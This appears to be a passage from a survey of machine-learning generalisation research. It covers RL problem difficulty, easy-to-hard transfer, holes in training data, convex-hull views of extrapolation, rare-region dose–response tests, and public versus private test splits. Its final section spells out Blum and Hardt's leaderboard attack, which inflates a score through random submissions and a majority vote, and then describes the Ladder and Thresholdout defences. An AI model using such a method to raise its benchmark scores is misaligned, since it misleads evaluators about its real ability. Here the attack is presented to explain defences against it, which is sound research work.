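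Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely, to copies of the same model. Each copy trained on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10 operations (8–10 in their appendix), 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. On test problems with two to ten operations, RL on any of these ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems, RL with 11–14 operations consistently raised pass@128, including on problems with 15–20, by as much as 42 percentage points. RL on the easiest or hardest range helped little, and in both cases the reward soon levelled off during training.

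The RL method helps explain this. It was GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the problem teaches the model almost nothing. Suppose the model makes six attempts, the number in Zhang and colleagues' estimate of computing cost, and succeeds on each with probability *p*. The chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

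$$1 - p^6 - (1-p)^6$$

This probability is 97% when *p* is 0.5, 26% when *p* is 0.05, and only 0.6% when *p* is 0.001. Nearly every problem with 17 to 20 operations would therefore be wasted. Problems inside the pre-training range still teach the model to be more consistent, but do little to train it to build longer solutions. The model occasionally solves problems just beyond that range, so RL can reinforce those successes. Zhang and colleagues call this region the model's "edge of competence" and recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many.

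The limit between in-distribution and extrapolation tests has to move when RL uses problems beyond it. After RL on problems with 11–14 operations, a test at 11–14 is in-distribution, and only the test at 15–20 still measures extrapolation. The model that practised on 17–20 operations did badly on problems like the ones it had just practised on, so it had failed to learn them rather than failed to extrapolate from them.

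How much RL adds also depends on the training before it. Zhang and colleagues fixed the RL range at 11–14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in pre-training. When that share was 20%, RL raised pass@128 at 15–20 operations by more than 22 points. When pre-training covered the harder problems more fully, scores were higher overall but RL added less. The team also tried mid-training, a stage of ordinary training before RL, mostly on problems with 11–14 operations. For the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on those problems by another 4–5%. These results come from very small models and one family of problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

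### Why reinforcement learning needs easier problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion about problems that are too hard. It analyses a task in which the model is given a starting point and a jumbled list of the links in two separate chains of *n* points each. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the final answer. An example is easy if the starting point is near the end of its chain.

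At first the model moves forward slightly more often than backward, and sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose it jumps to a wrong place with probability 10% at each step and otherwise moves forward. It then reaches the end without a jump 73% of the time from three steps away, but only 0.5% of the time from 50 steps away. After a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward on a distant example is nearly random and gives almost no information about which steps were good.

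Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two things about a simplified transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with a single layer. Let *c* be the share of training examples that start within some fixed number of steps of the end. If *c* is above zero, then under a further condition on the spread of the examples, the model learns to move forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, from any starting point, within a training time of order

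$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This result covers the strictest cut-off split, in which every training example is easy (*c* = 1). If every training example needs at least some fixed fraction of *n* steps, the model's behaviour barely changes unless training time is exponential in *n*. The positive result applies to each step separately, so errors accumulate over a walk. With ε at 1%, the model completes a 100-step walk without error only about 37% of the time.

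They also tested the idea on arithmetic problems with two language models. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general three-billion-parameter model with no earlier training on this task. The other had been pre-trained on easier versions of the task. They trained both models with RL, then tested them at a single difficulty level.

| RL problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at level 15 | Task-specific model, tested at level 20 |
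|---|---|---|
| Test level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Lower levels only | 91.6% (levels 1–10) | 78.7% (levels 1–17) |

The last row is a cut-off split, and it beat training on the test level by a wide margin. To test whether variety was the cause, the team kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest level and the amount of training the same, and changed only whether easy problems were present. Accuracy on hard problems was still substantially higher with easy problems included. However, training only on very simple problems failed, although the theorem allows for it in the idealised task. It is not yet known how low the cut-off can be before extrapolation fails.

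Easy problems are useful when the model still has something to learn from them, so this result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose easiest RL range brought no gains in pass@128. Their models had already practised those problems in pre-training, whereas Qwen2.5 was new to the task.

### Fine-tuning on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues tested ordinary benchmark questions, which are less tidy than generated problems. They had sorted each of six datasets by fitted difficulty into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned (further trained) seven existing models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each on the questions and answers in a single bin. They then tested each model on the other nine bins and compared its scores with those from before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin, which gave a grid of gains and losses.

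Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on other easy bins but much worse from the middle of the range upwards. Far from the training bin, scores sometimes fell below those of the model before fine-tuning, both on easier and on harder questions. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. On school science (ARC), scores changed almost nowhere. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen models improved moderately across bins but Llama models mostly did not.

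Some bins were small. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions and a tenth of MuSR about 76, so a score near 50% in one of those bins has a standard error of roughly five or six points, and single cells in the grid are weak evidence on their own. Fine-tuning on so few questions may also have taught the models a style of answering more than any skill. Still, the pattern around neighbouring bins appeared across model sizes and in both families, which is good evidence that training on one narrow band of difficulty is a poor way to improve a model across the whole range.

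### Why studies of easy and hard training data disagree

Other studies reached quite different conclusions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* that hard data improved a model's consistency more than easy data did. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reported in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that the hardest examples gave the largest gains. Ding and colleagues, who built the difficulty ratings in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found the best results when training and test difficulty matched. Kordi and colleagues compare these studies.

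| Study | Most useful training data | Basis of the difficulty ratings | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Easy, almost as good as hard | People and models | Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, simple classifiers on the model's internal values |
| Yang and colleagues | Hard | People | Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt |
| Pikus and colleagues | Hardest | Models | RL |
| Ding and colleagues | Similar to the test | People and models | Fine-tuning |
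| Kordi and colleagues | Similar to the test | Models | Fine-tuning |

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compare easy training data with hard training data, while Kordi and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Both findings can hold at once. On ARC, where hardly any bin helped with any other, easy data would be almost as good as hard data because neither helped much. Kordi and colleagues also leave out the results for training and testing on the same bin, since the questions would be identical, so their grid does not directly measure how much hard training data helps with equally hard questions.

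It also matters whether difficulty is measured for people or for models, since the two are only weakly related on most of these datasets. If they were completely unrelated, the questions people find easy and those they find hard would contain the same mix of difficulties for a model. Training on either set would then prepare the model equally well for the other, and transfer from easy to hard would look perfect even though the model had not extrapolated. Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated transfer for roughly this reason. But human difficulty is still the right measure for testing whether a model can learn from questions people are able to answer and then handle ones they find too hard. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested this and found that reward models, which score other models' answers, could transfer from easy to hard tasks even where the models producing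 the answers might not.

Wide bins make transfer look better too. If a designer splits ten bins into an easy half and a hard half, the halves are five bins apart on average, and the hardest questions in the easy half are close in difficulty to the easiest in the hard half. The widest gap in Kordi and colleagues' grid is nine bins. A half also contains five times as many questions as a tenth, which for their MATH data means 662 instead of about 132. A fairer comparison would give every model the same number of training questions and vary only the difficulty gap between training and test questions.

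The training method probably explains some of the rest. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards a given answer even when the model can't work it out, while RL can only reinforce what the model does itself. Pikus and colleagues found that the hardest examples work best under RL, which seems to contradict Ran-Milo and colleagues. But the hardest questions in an ordinary dataset may still be ones that the model sometimes gets right. If so, they are at the edge of its competence, where Zhang and colleagues recommend training. Researchers could check this by reporting the model's success rate on each group of questions before training, instead of only labelling the groups easy and hard.

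Another weakness of studies of existing language models is that they limit difficulty only in the last stage of training. The models may have seen much harder questions, or even the test questions themselves, in pre-training, as Kordi and colleagues acknowledge. Good results on hard questions could then mean that easy examples brought out an ability the model already had. The mazes and the generated arithmetic are therefore better evidence about extrapolation itself, even though they are further from everyday use. They show that a system can extrapolate far beyond its training examples when it is trained the right way, while Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that this shouldn't be assumed.

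### Harder problems and unfamiliar ones

*OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, distinguishes three kinds of generalisation: exploratory (harder problems of a familiar type), compositional (problems that combine skills learned separately) and transformative (problems that need a new approach). Splitting the data at a cut-off length or size tests only the exploratory kind.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, compared making problems harder with writing the same problem in a new way. Their main task gives the steps of a job such as preparing a salad, how long each step takes, and which steps must come before others. The model has to find the shortest possible time for the whole job if any number of steps can run in parallel. This amounts to finding the longest path through a graph, so the team could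 present each problem in ordinary language, as a bare graph or as computer code without changing the solution.

The researchers measured difficulty by adding up the points and links in each graph, and trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a total of 14 or less. Every training method except fine-tuning on final answers without any working improved results on larger problems in the same format, and RL did best. The models had much more trouble when the format changed. Those trained only on graphs or code often gained nothing on problems in ordinary language, and some got worse. After training on graphs, one model added up all the times in the text and ignored that steps could overlap.

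Training on both formats helped only when the graphs came first. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 40 rounds of RL on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, and it solved 78.2% of the language problems. It solved 69.8% after 80 rounds on ordinary language alone, and only 43.1% when the order of the two formats was reversed.

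## Holes and rare cases inside the training range

A problem beyond the training range is usually both unfamiliar and harder, so a system that fails on it may never have learned the rule, or may have learned it and made a mistake somewhere in a long calculation. Testing inside a hole, a gap within the training range, distinguishes these explanations. Suppose a model trains on arithmetic problems with two to six operations and with ten to fourteen, and is tested on problems with eight. If it passes on both sides of the hole and fails inside it, length can't be the reason, because the model can solve longer problems.

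The friction holes in the vehicle dataset were easy tests because friction varies smoothly, but many parameters have no intermediate values. A command either contains a word or doesn't, and a junction either has traffic lights or doesn't. When a designer removes a combination of such features from the training data, the system's behaviour on that combination depends on which of many possible rules it learned.

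### What a network learns about cases it never sees

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case of a hole in the training data. The network trains on every input outside an excluded region and learns to answer them all correctly. Its score, called generalisation on the unseen, is its average error inside the region. Different rules can fit the training data equally well, so any error comes from which one the network learned, not from an unlucky training sample.

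The simplest case has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. The training set contains only examples with x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct answer, x₁x₂ | Simplest fitting rule, x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 |

Every rule that fits the training data has the form

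$$x_1x_2 + (1-x_2)\,\Delta(x)$$

where Δ can be any function at all, because 1 − x₂ is zero throughout training. Setting Δ to zero gives the product, and setting it to x₁ gives the rule "answer x₁". To say which of these is simpler, Abbe and colleagues write each rule as a sum of products of inputs. The rule's degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. A network that prefers the lowest degree will learn x₁, which has the wrong sign on every unseen input. Tossing a coin would get half of them right.

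Because x₂ never varies in training, x₂ = −1 lies outside the training range. If training instead includes every combination of ±1 inputs except x₁ = x₂ = −1, the missing case is a true hole. The lowest-degree rule that fits the training data is then x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 in the hole, where the correct answer is +1.

The evidence for this preference for low degree is stronger for some types of network than for others. Abbe and colleagues prove it for random features models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights learn. The proof covers targets that depend on a fixed number of the inputs, in the limit of many inputs and a very wide network, with suitable activation functions (the curve each unit applies to its input). Training the output weights from zero finds the smallest ones that fit the data. With *d* inputs, terms of degree *k* appear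 only weakly in the random features, so producing one takes squared weights of order *dᵏ*. For 15 inputs, that is of order 15 for x₁ and 225 for x₁x₂, so training produces the rule that uses x₁.

They also prove this preference for two kinds of linear network, but only when the target is itself linear, one input never changes and the starting weights are small. A linear network can't compute a product, so the proof shows only that the network almost ignores the frozen input and treats its effect as a constant. For transformers the evidence is experimental. With 15 inputs and the both-negative hole above, transformers learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. The preference is weaker with ReLU, a common activation function, and some other networks show it only approximately.

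The same preference offers one explanation for why networks struggle with longer problems. Suppose the correct answer is the product of *k* inputs, but training shows only inputs with at most *r* values of −1. A rule of degree *r* or less always fits such data. Abbe and colleagues prove that when *r* is less than *k*, the squared error of the lowest-degree rule is larger than

$$\binom{k-1}{r}^2$$

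For *k* = 10 and *r* = 5, that is 15,876, whereas always answering 0 would give an error of 1.

None of this makes the network a bad learner. In the two-input example, nothing in the training data suggests that x₂ matters, and a person shown the same examples might well answer x₁ too. Abbe and colleagues write that on the unseen region "all bets are off". A test like this shows which answer the network defaults to when the training data don't determine one. A designer can conclude that a system failed to learn a rule only if the rest of the training data contain enough evidence for it.

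### Inputs with more than two values

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) examines whether the result holds when inputs can take more than two values. For random features models, it holds in two special settings, one with very small random weights and one that represents the values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. It does not hold in general when the values are ordinary integers or real numbers.

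In one example, the correct answer is always 1, and the input x₁ is also 1 throughout training. The lowest-degree rule is to answer 1 and ignore x₁. With one choice of activation function, a random features model instead learned approximately 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which depends on x₁ even though x₁ never varied in training. At x₁ = −2, this gives about −0.2, but the correct answer is still 1.

They also trained a transformer to multiply two inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1, with at least one of them always equal to 1 in training. The lowest-degree rule is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a moderate learning rate, the transformer settled close to a rule of degree four:

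$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[x_1+x_2+x_1x_2-1+(1-x_1^2)(1-x_2^2)\right]$$

On these three values, the formula gives the smaller of the two inputs. This fits the training data perfectly, because when one input is 1, the product equals the other input, which is never larger than 1. Inside the hole, the formula gives the right answer only when both inputs are 0. A rule can be simple to describe and still have a high degree, so degree does not reliably predict what a network will learn. For most realistic systems, the designer has to leave the hole in the training data and test what the system does there.

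### Removing the middle of a variable's range

In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) used existing tables of measurements to test models on holes in the training range. They sorted the rows by one input variable, removed the middle third as a test set and trained on the remaining rows, except for a tenth of those kept for validation. They repeated this for every input variable, so a table with eight inputs gave eight "gap splits".

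They studied how confident a network is in its predictions. A Bayesian neural network predicts a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and the range should widen where the network has no data. They scored each method by the log-likelihood of the true values, which penalises confident errors.

Mean-field variational inference, a popular method that treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others, was among the best methods on random splits but failed badly on the gap splits of two datasets, energy and naval. Ordinary training, which has no uncertainty over the weights, also failed on both, scoring dozens or hundreds of nats worse than the best method. A method that scores ten nats worse gives the true value about 22,000 times less probability density. Only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits and avoided such failures on the gap splits.

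Foong and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the mean-field method could never have passed. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights, the uncertainty is a convex function of the input, so it can't rise in the middle and fall on both sides. A random split would never reveal this, because its test points lie among the training points.

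On three other datasets (power, protein and wine), ordinary training was competitive with the Bayesian methods even in the gaps, so some gaps make little difference. One likely reason is the choice of variable, since a gap in a variable that doesn't affect the output tests nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) adapted the procedure but cut gaps only in variables that correlate strongly with the output, such as the cement content of concrete when predicting its strength. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022), variational inference and ordinary training still failed completely on the naval splits.

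Removing the middle third of the rows may also leave a gap much narrower than a third of the range if most values cluster around the average. A designer with a scenario generator can set the gap's width directly.

### Withholding combinations of familiar parts

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The commands use 13 words and the answers use six actions. Lake and Baroni trained several kinds of recurrent network, which read a command one word at a time, and tested them on four splits.

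| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, all other commands in full | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only on its own, all other commands in full | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split was so easy that one network trained on just 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy on the rest. The second row is a cut-off split of the kind described earlier. Part of the difficulty there was stopping after the right number of actions. When the researchers supplied that number, the best network's overall accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still fell from about 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48.

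The "jump" split leaves a hole in the space of combinations. Its test commands are neither longer nor more complicated than those the network handles correctly with "walk" or "run". Unlike in the two-input example, the training data also contain good evidence for the rule, since they show what "twice" or "around left" does to several other verbs. The failure is therefore evidence about how the network learns.

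The network did much better on "turn left" than on "jump" because it had seen the left-turn action many times in training. It never saw "turn left twice", but commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn. The jump action occurred only with the bare command "jump". A designer who removes something from the training inputs therefore also needs to check whether it still appears in the training answers.

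The network scored 90% on the "turn left" split, but in a typical run all 45 errors came from commands joining "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A designer who looked only at the score would have assumed that the network had nearly learned the rule.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) proposed new splits that recombine words the network already knows well, such as "jump", "around" and "right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these splits gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still led to the conclusion that the networks do not learn compositionally. The paper adds that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together,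 did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors.

Researchers also designed networks with the "jump" problem in mind. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement over other recurrent networks. Lake and Baroni had warned that special mechanisms for copying new words might solve SCAN without helping with broader problems. Such narrow solutions are more likely when the hole is well known. The hole also disappears for a large language model, because it has been trained on many sentences containing "jump" before it sees a SCAN command.

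*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used one generator to produce eight train–test splits. The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human IQ test in which the solver chooses one of eight pictures to complete a three-by-three grid. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule is a triple of a relation, an object and an attribute. For example, a rule might make the colour of the shapes get steadily darker along each row.

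| Split | What training leaves out | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the individual test puzzles | Ordinary held-out test |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | Many small holes |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the colour and size values | Beyond the edge |
| Shape–colour and line–type (two splits) | All rules about the colour of shapes, or about the type of lines | Missing combination |
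| Triples | 7 of the 29 possible rules | Missing combination |
| Pairs of triples | 40 of 400 pairs of rules occurring together | Missing combination |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes occurring together | Missing combination |

Every test puzzle in the last seven splits involves something that training left out, so a system can't raise its score on easy cases. Barrett and colleagues' network did well at combining known relations in new ways but badly at applying them to unfamiliar things. Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as solve the puzzle, markedly improved its generalisation. On the neutral split, a standard convolutional network did only slightly better than a network that was given only the eight answer choices, so the other seven splits would be uninformative for a system like that.

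*Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* (2021) used six of these eight splits, and *Slot Abstractors* (2024) still treated the seven non-neutral ones as tests of out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Whether test points ever lie inside the training data

So far, interpolation has meant that every parameter lies between its lowest and highest training values. A stricter definition uses the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A test point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation otherwise.

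Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that under this definition, interpolation almost never happens in datasets with more than 100 dimensions. For example, with only two points, such as two pins on a board, the hull is just the line between them, and a third pin placed at random will almost certainly miss it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point for any dataset with more dimensions than points, and concludes that computing the hull is then useless. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds that the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near their boundary, so even new points from the training distribution tend to fall outside the hull.

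One response is that networks don't work with raw pixels, so the hull should be drawn in the space of features they have learned. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, tried this with the 64 numbers in a network's last hidden layer. All the test images of standard datasets still lay outside the hull, on CIFAR-10 by between 1% and 27% of its diameter. This distance mattered, because accuracy fell from over 90% to 33% when the researchers moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull. They propose still using the word "extrapolation" for classifying images outside the hull, but only for the kind of task that the training data define, since nobody expects a network trained on animals and vehicles to read X-rays.

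Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to find the smaller space underlying the last hidden layer's activity. Most test points were inside the hull in that space, and better models had lower-dimensional spaces. The two results are compatible because a point can be outside the hull in 64 dimensions and inside it after compression, so whether a system interpolates depends on the space in which the researcher draws the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test point's closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull.

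A more basic defect for a graded dataset is that the hull can't show a hole. The hull has no dents or gaps, so removing every road with friction between 0.4 and 0.5 leaves the hull of the friction values unchanged. In a space of two or three parameters, the hole lies inside the hull and counts as covered. Nearly every new camera image falls outside the hull of the training images, even in an ordinary random test, so the hull can't separate the hole from its surroundings there either.

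It is therefore better to define holes over scenario parameters than over pixels. There are few parameters and the designer knows their exact values, so a generator can remove every scenario in a region and then produce test scenarios just inside and just outside it. This is not possible with pixels, because a slight turn of the camera changes nearly all of them without changing the task. However, the designer's parameters may not match what the system relies on, as in the "turn left" example. A useful check on whether the hole is unfamiliar to the system is to measure how close the held-out scenarios are to the training scenarios in the system's own learned features.

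### Rare regions as a dose–response test

Testing in a hole shows which rule a system uses when it has no data, and testing in a rare region can show how much data it takes to change that rule. A designer can measure that amount with a dose–response experiment, a method from medicine. The designer trains several copies of the system on datasets of the same size but with different shares of the region, perhaps 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, then tests every copy on the same set of scenarios, including plenty from the region.

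If a region makes up a share *p* of the training distribution and the designer draws *n* scenarios at random, the expected number from the region is *np*. The chance of drawing none at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

With one expected example, the region has no examples 37% of the time. This falls to 5% with three expected examples and about 0.7% with five. At low doses, two copies of the same experiment could therefore differ simply because one had no examples from the region. Fixing the number of examples avoids this.

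Rare regions also contain accidental holes. In the vehicle dataset, 1% of the 90,000 training scenarios have four obstacles, which gives 900 examples. Dividing these into 60 friction bands of width 0.01 leaves about 15 per band. Splitting each band into ten by obstacle speed leaves an average of 1.5 per cell, and about 22% of the cells would be empty. Training would then miss many combinations of friction and obstacle speed on four-obstacle roads, though the designer may think of these roads as rare but covered.

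A system may also do badly in a rare region because training does little to correct its errors there. If the region makes up 1% of the data, failing on all of it adds at most one percentage point to the error rate. Ignoring the fourth obstacle raised the three-obstacle controller's error rate by only that much.

Lake and Baroni ran a small experiment of this kind on the "jump" split. They added different numbers of combined "jump" commands to the training data and tested on the rest.

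| Different combined "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on new ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

Lake and Baroni kept "jump" at about 10% of training presentations, so the improvement came from variety and not from seeing the word more often. They point out that a learner with a general rule should need few or no combined examples, whereas these networks improved gradually. Still, with 32 examples the networks could handle most of the thousands of remaining combinations, so they were doing much more than memorising.

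Zhang and colleagues varied how many arithmetic stories about schools their small language models saw in pre-training. Stories about zoos covered 2 to 20 operations, while those about schools were rare and mostly limited to the simplest, two-operation problems. The researchers then applied RL and tested the models on school stories of increasing length.

| School stories in pre-training | School stories in RL | Result on school stories |
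|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, with 2 operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 50% | Strong transfer, up to 20 operations |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 0–1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 10% | pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2–20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

The first three rows suggest a threshold between 0.1% and 1%. A likely explanation for the failure at 0.1% is that the models almost never solved a school problem during RL, which left RL almost nothing to reinforce. Consistent with this, the reward stayed flat in the runs with minimal exposure. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the failure. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens and no problem was longer than 2,048 tokens, so even 0.1% amounts to roughly 5,000 problems or more.

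In the last row, the rare stories covered the full range of lengths, and 0.1% was enough even though RL used no school stories. The same share of very simple stories was not enough. The range of lengths apparently made the difference, so 1% is not a general threshold for how much exposure a system needs. A dose–response test has to report what the rare examples contain as well as how many there are.

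In the first three rows, RL included school stories with up to 20 operations, so the experiment tests whether rare early exposure lets later training succeed. It doesn't show that the models could extend two-operation school stories to 20 operations without further training.

Making a rare case more common can also improve a system without enlarging its training set. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a programming language for generating scenes, such as a road with one car partly hidden behind another. They took 5,000 images from an existing synthetic dataset for training a car detector and replaced 250 of them (5%), chosen at random, with images of partly hidden cars. They repeated this with eight random selections and averaged the results.

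| Test images | Measure | Original training set | With 5% hidden cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Precision | 62.8% | 68.9% |
| Partly hidden cars | Recall | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original dataset | Precision | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Original dataset | Recall | 37.1% | 37.0% |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that correctly mark a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds. Precision on hidden cars rose without any loss on the original images. The gain was uneven, though, and results varied across the original training runs by about six points, roughly the size of the gain. The detector had already trained on many overlapping cars in the original dataset. The same short program generated both the 250 extra images and the test images of hidden cars, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to that program's scenes. A second program with a different layout would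 help to check this.

Fremont and colleagues also tried to fix a single failure, an image in which their detector had mistaken one car for three. Replacing 10% of the training set with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of that image lowered precision on a general test from 82.9% to 78.7%. They had identified the car's closeness to the camera as one cause of the failure. Replacing the same share of the training set with varied scenes of cars close to the camera raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%, although recall fell by about one percentage point.

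## Dividing scenarios between public and private tests

Fremont and colleagues compared ways of repairing their car detector by testing each version. Each test also gave them a little information about the test images. After enough rounds, developers can end up fitting their system to the test, so a graded dataset has a private test as well as a public one. Its designer has to decide how different to make the two tests and how much to tell developers about their scores during development.

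### How scores give away hidden answers

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, often publishes the test questions and hides the answers. Entrants upload their predictions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets an entrant raise this score without learning anything about the task.

1. The attacker submits many lists of random answers. Each gets about 50% right, give or take 0.8 percentage points.
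2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored above 50%. On average, these match 50.6% of the hidden answers.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The vote combines many small advantages. If *m* lists are each right with probability ½ + ε on any question, the majority is right with probability about Φ(2ε√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After 100 random submissions, the vote would match about 54% of the hidden answers, and after 1,000 about 61%. On new questions it would still be right only half the time. Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the attack inflates the score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

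Honest developers do something similar by accident, because some of the changes they keep raised the score only by luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists everyday examples, such as tuning a model's settings or deciding when to stop training. Developers who choose all their models before seeing any scores can correct for the number tested, but this correction fails when each new model depends on earlier scores.

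### Limiting what each submission reveals

Kaggle's main defence is to divide the hidden answers into two parts, one for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking after the contest closes. Kaggle also limits how often entrants can submit and rounds their scores to five decimal places. The rounding gives no protection, because Blum and Hardt's attack works whenever scores are rounded more finely than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. For 4,000 answers, that threshold is 1.6 percentage points.

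Coarser feedback does help, and an argument by Dwork and colleagues shows how much. If developers receive *k* bits of feedback (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), they can have received at most $2^k$ different sequences of feedback, so they can have ended up with at most $2^k$ different systems. For any one system chosen in advance, the chance that its score on *n* random scenarios is wrong by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance for the system they finally choose is therefore at most

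$$2^k \cdot 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 scenarios and 20 bits of feedback, the chance of an error above ten percentage points is at most 0.4%. With 30 bits, the formula gives a number above one, which is no guarantee at all. An exact score out of 1,000 carries about ten bits, so the 0.4% limit covers 20 pass-or-fail results or only two exact scores. This is a worst case, and most developers' use of the feedback causes far less error.

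Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again. Most random lists fail to set a new record, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. The Ladder's worst-case error is of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this error by about 1.26, but multiplies the attack's effect on an ordinary leaderboard by ten. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, so the method does little harm to honest entrants. It assumes that each entrant uses only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of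 accounts.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares a system's average score on the training set with its average on the hidden set. If the two are close, developers receive only confirmation of that. If they differ, developers receive the hidden-set average with calibrated random noise added. Developers can then get answers to a number of questions exponential in the hidden set's size, as long as the number of times they overfit is at most about the square of that size.

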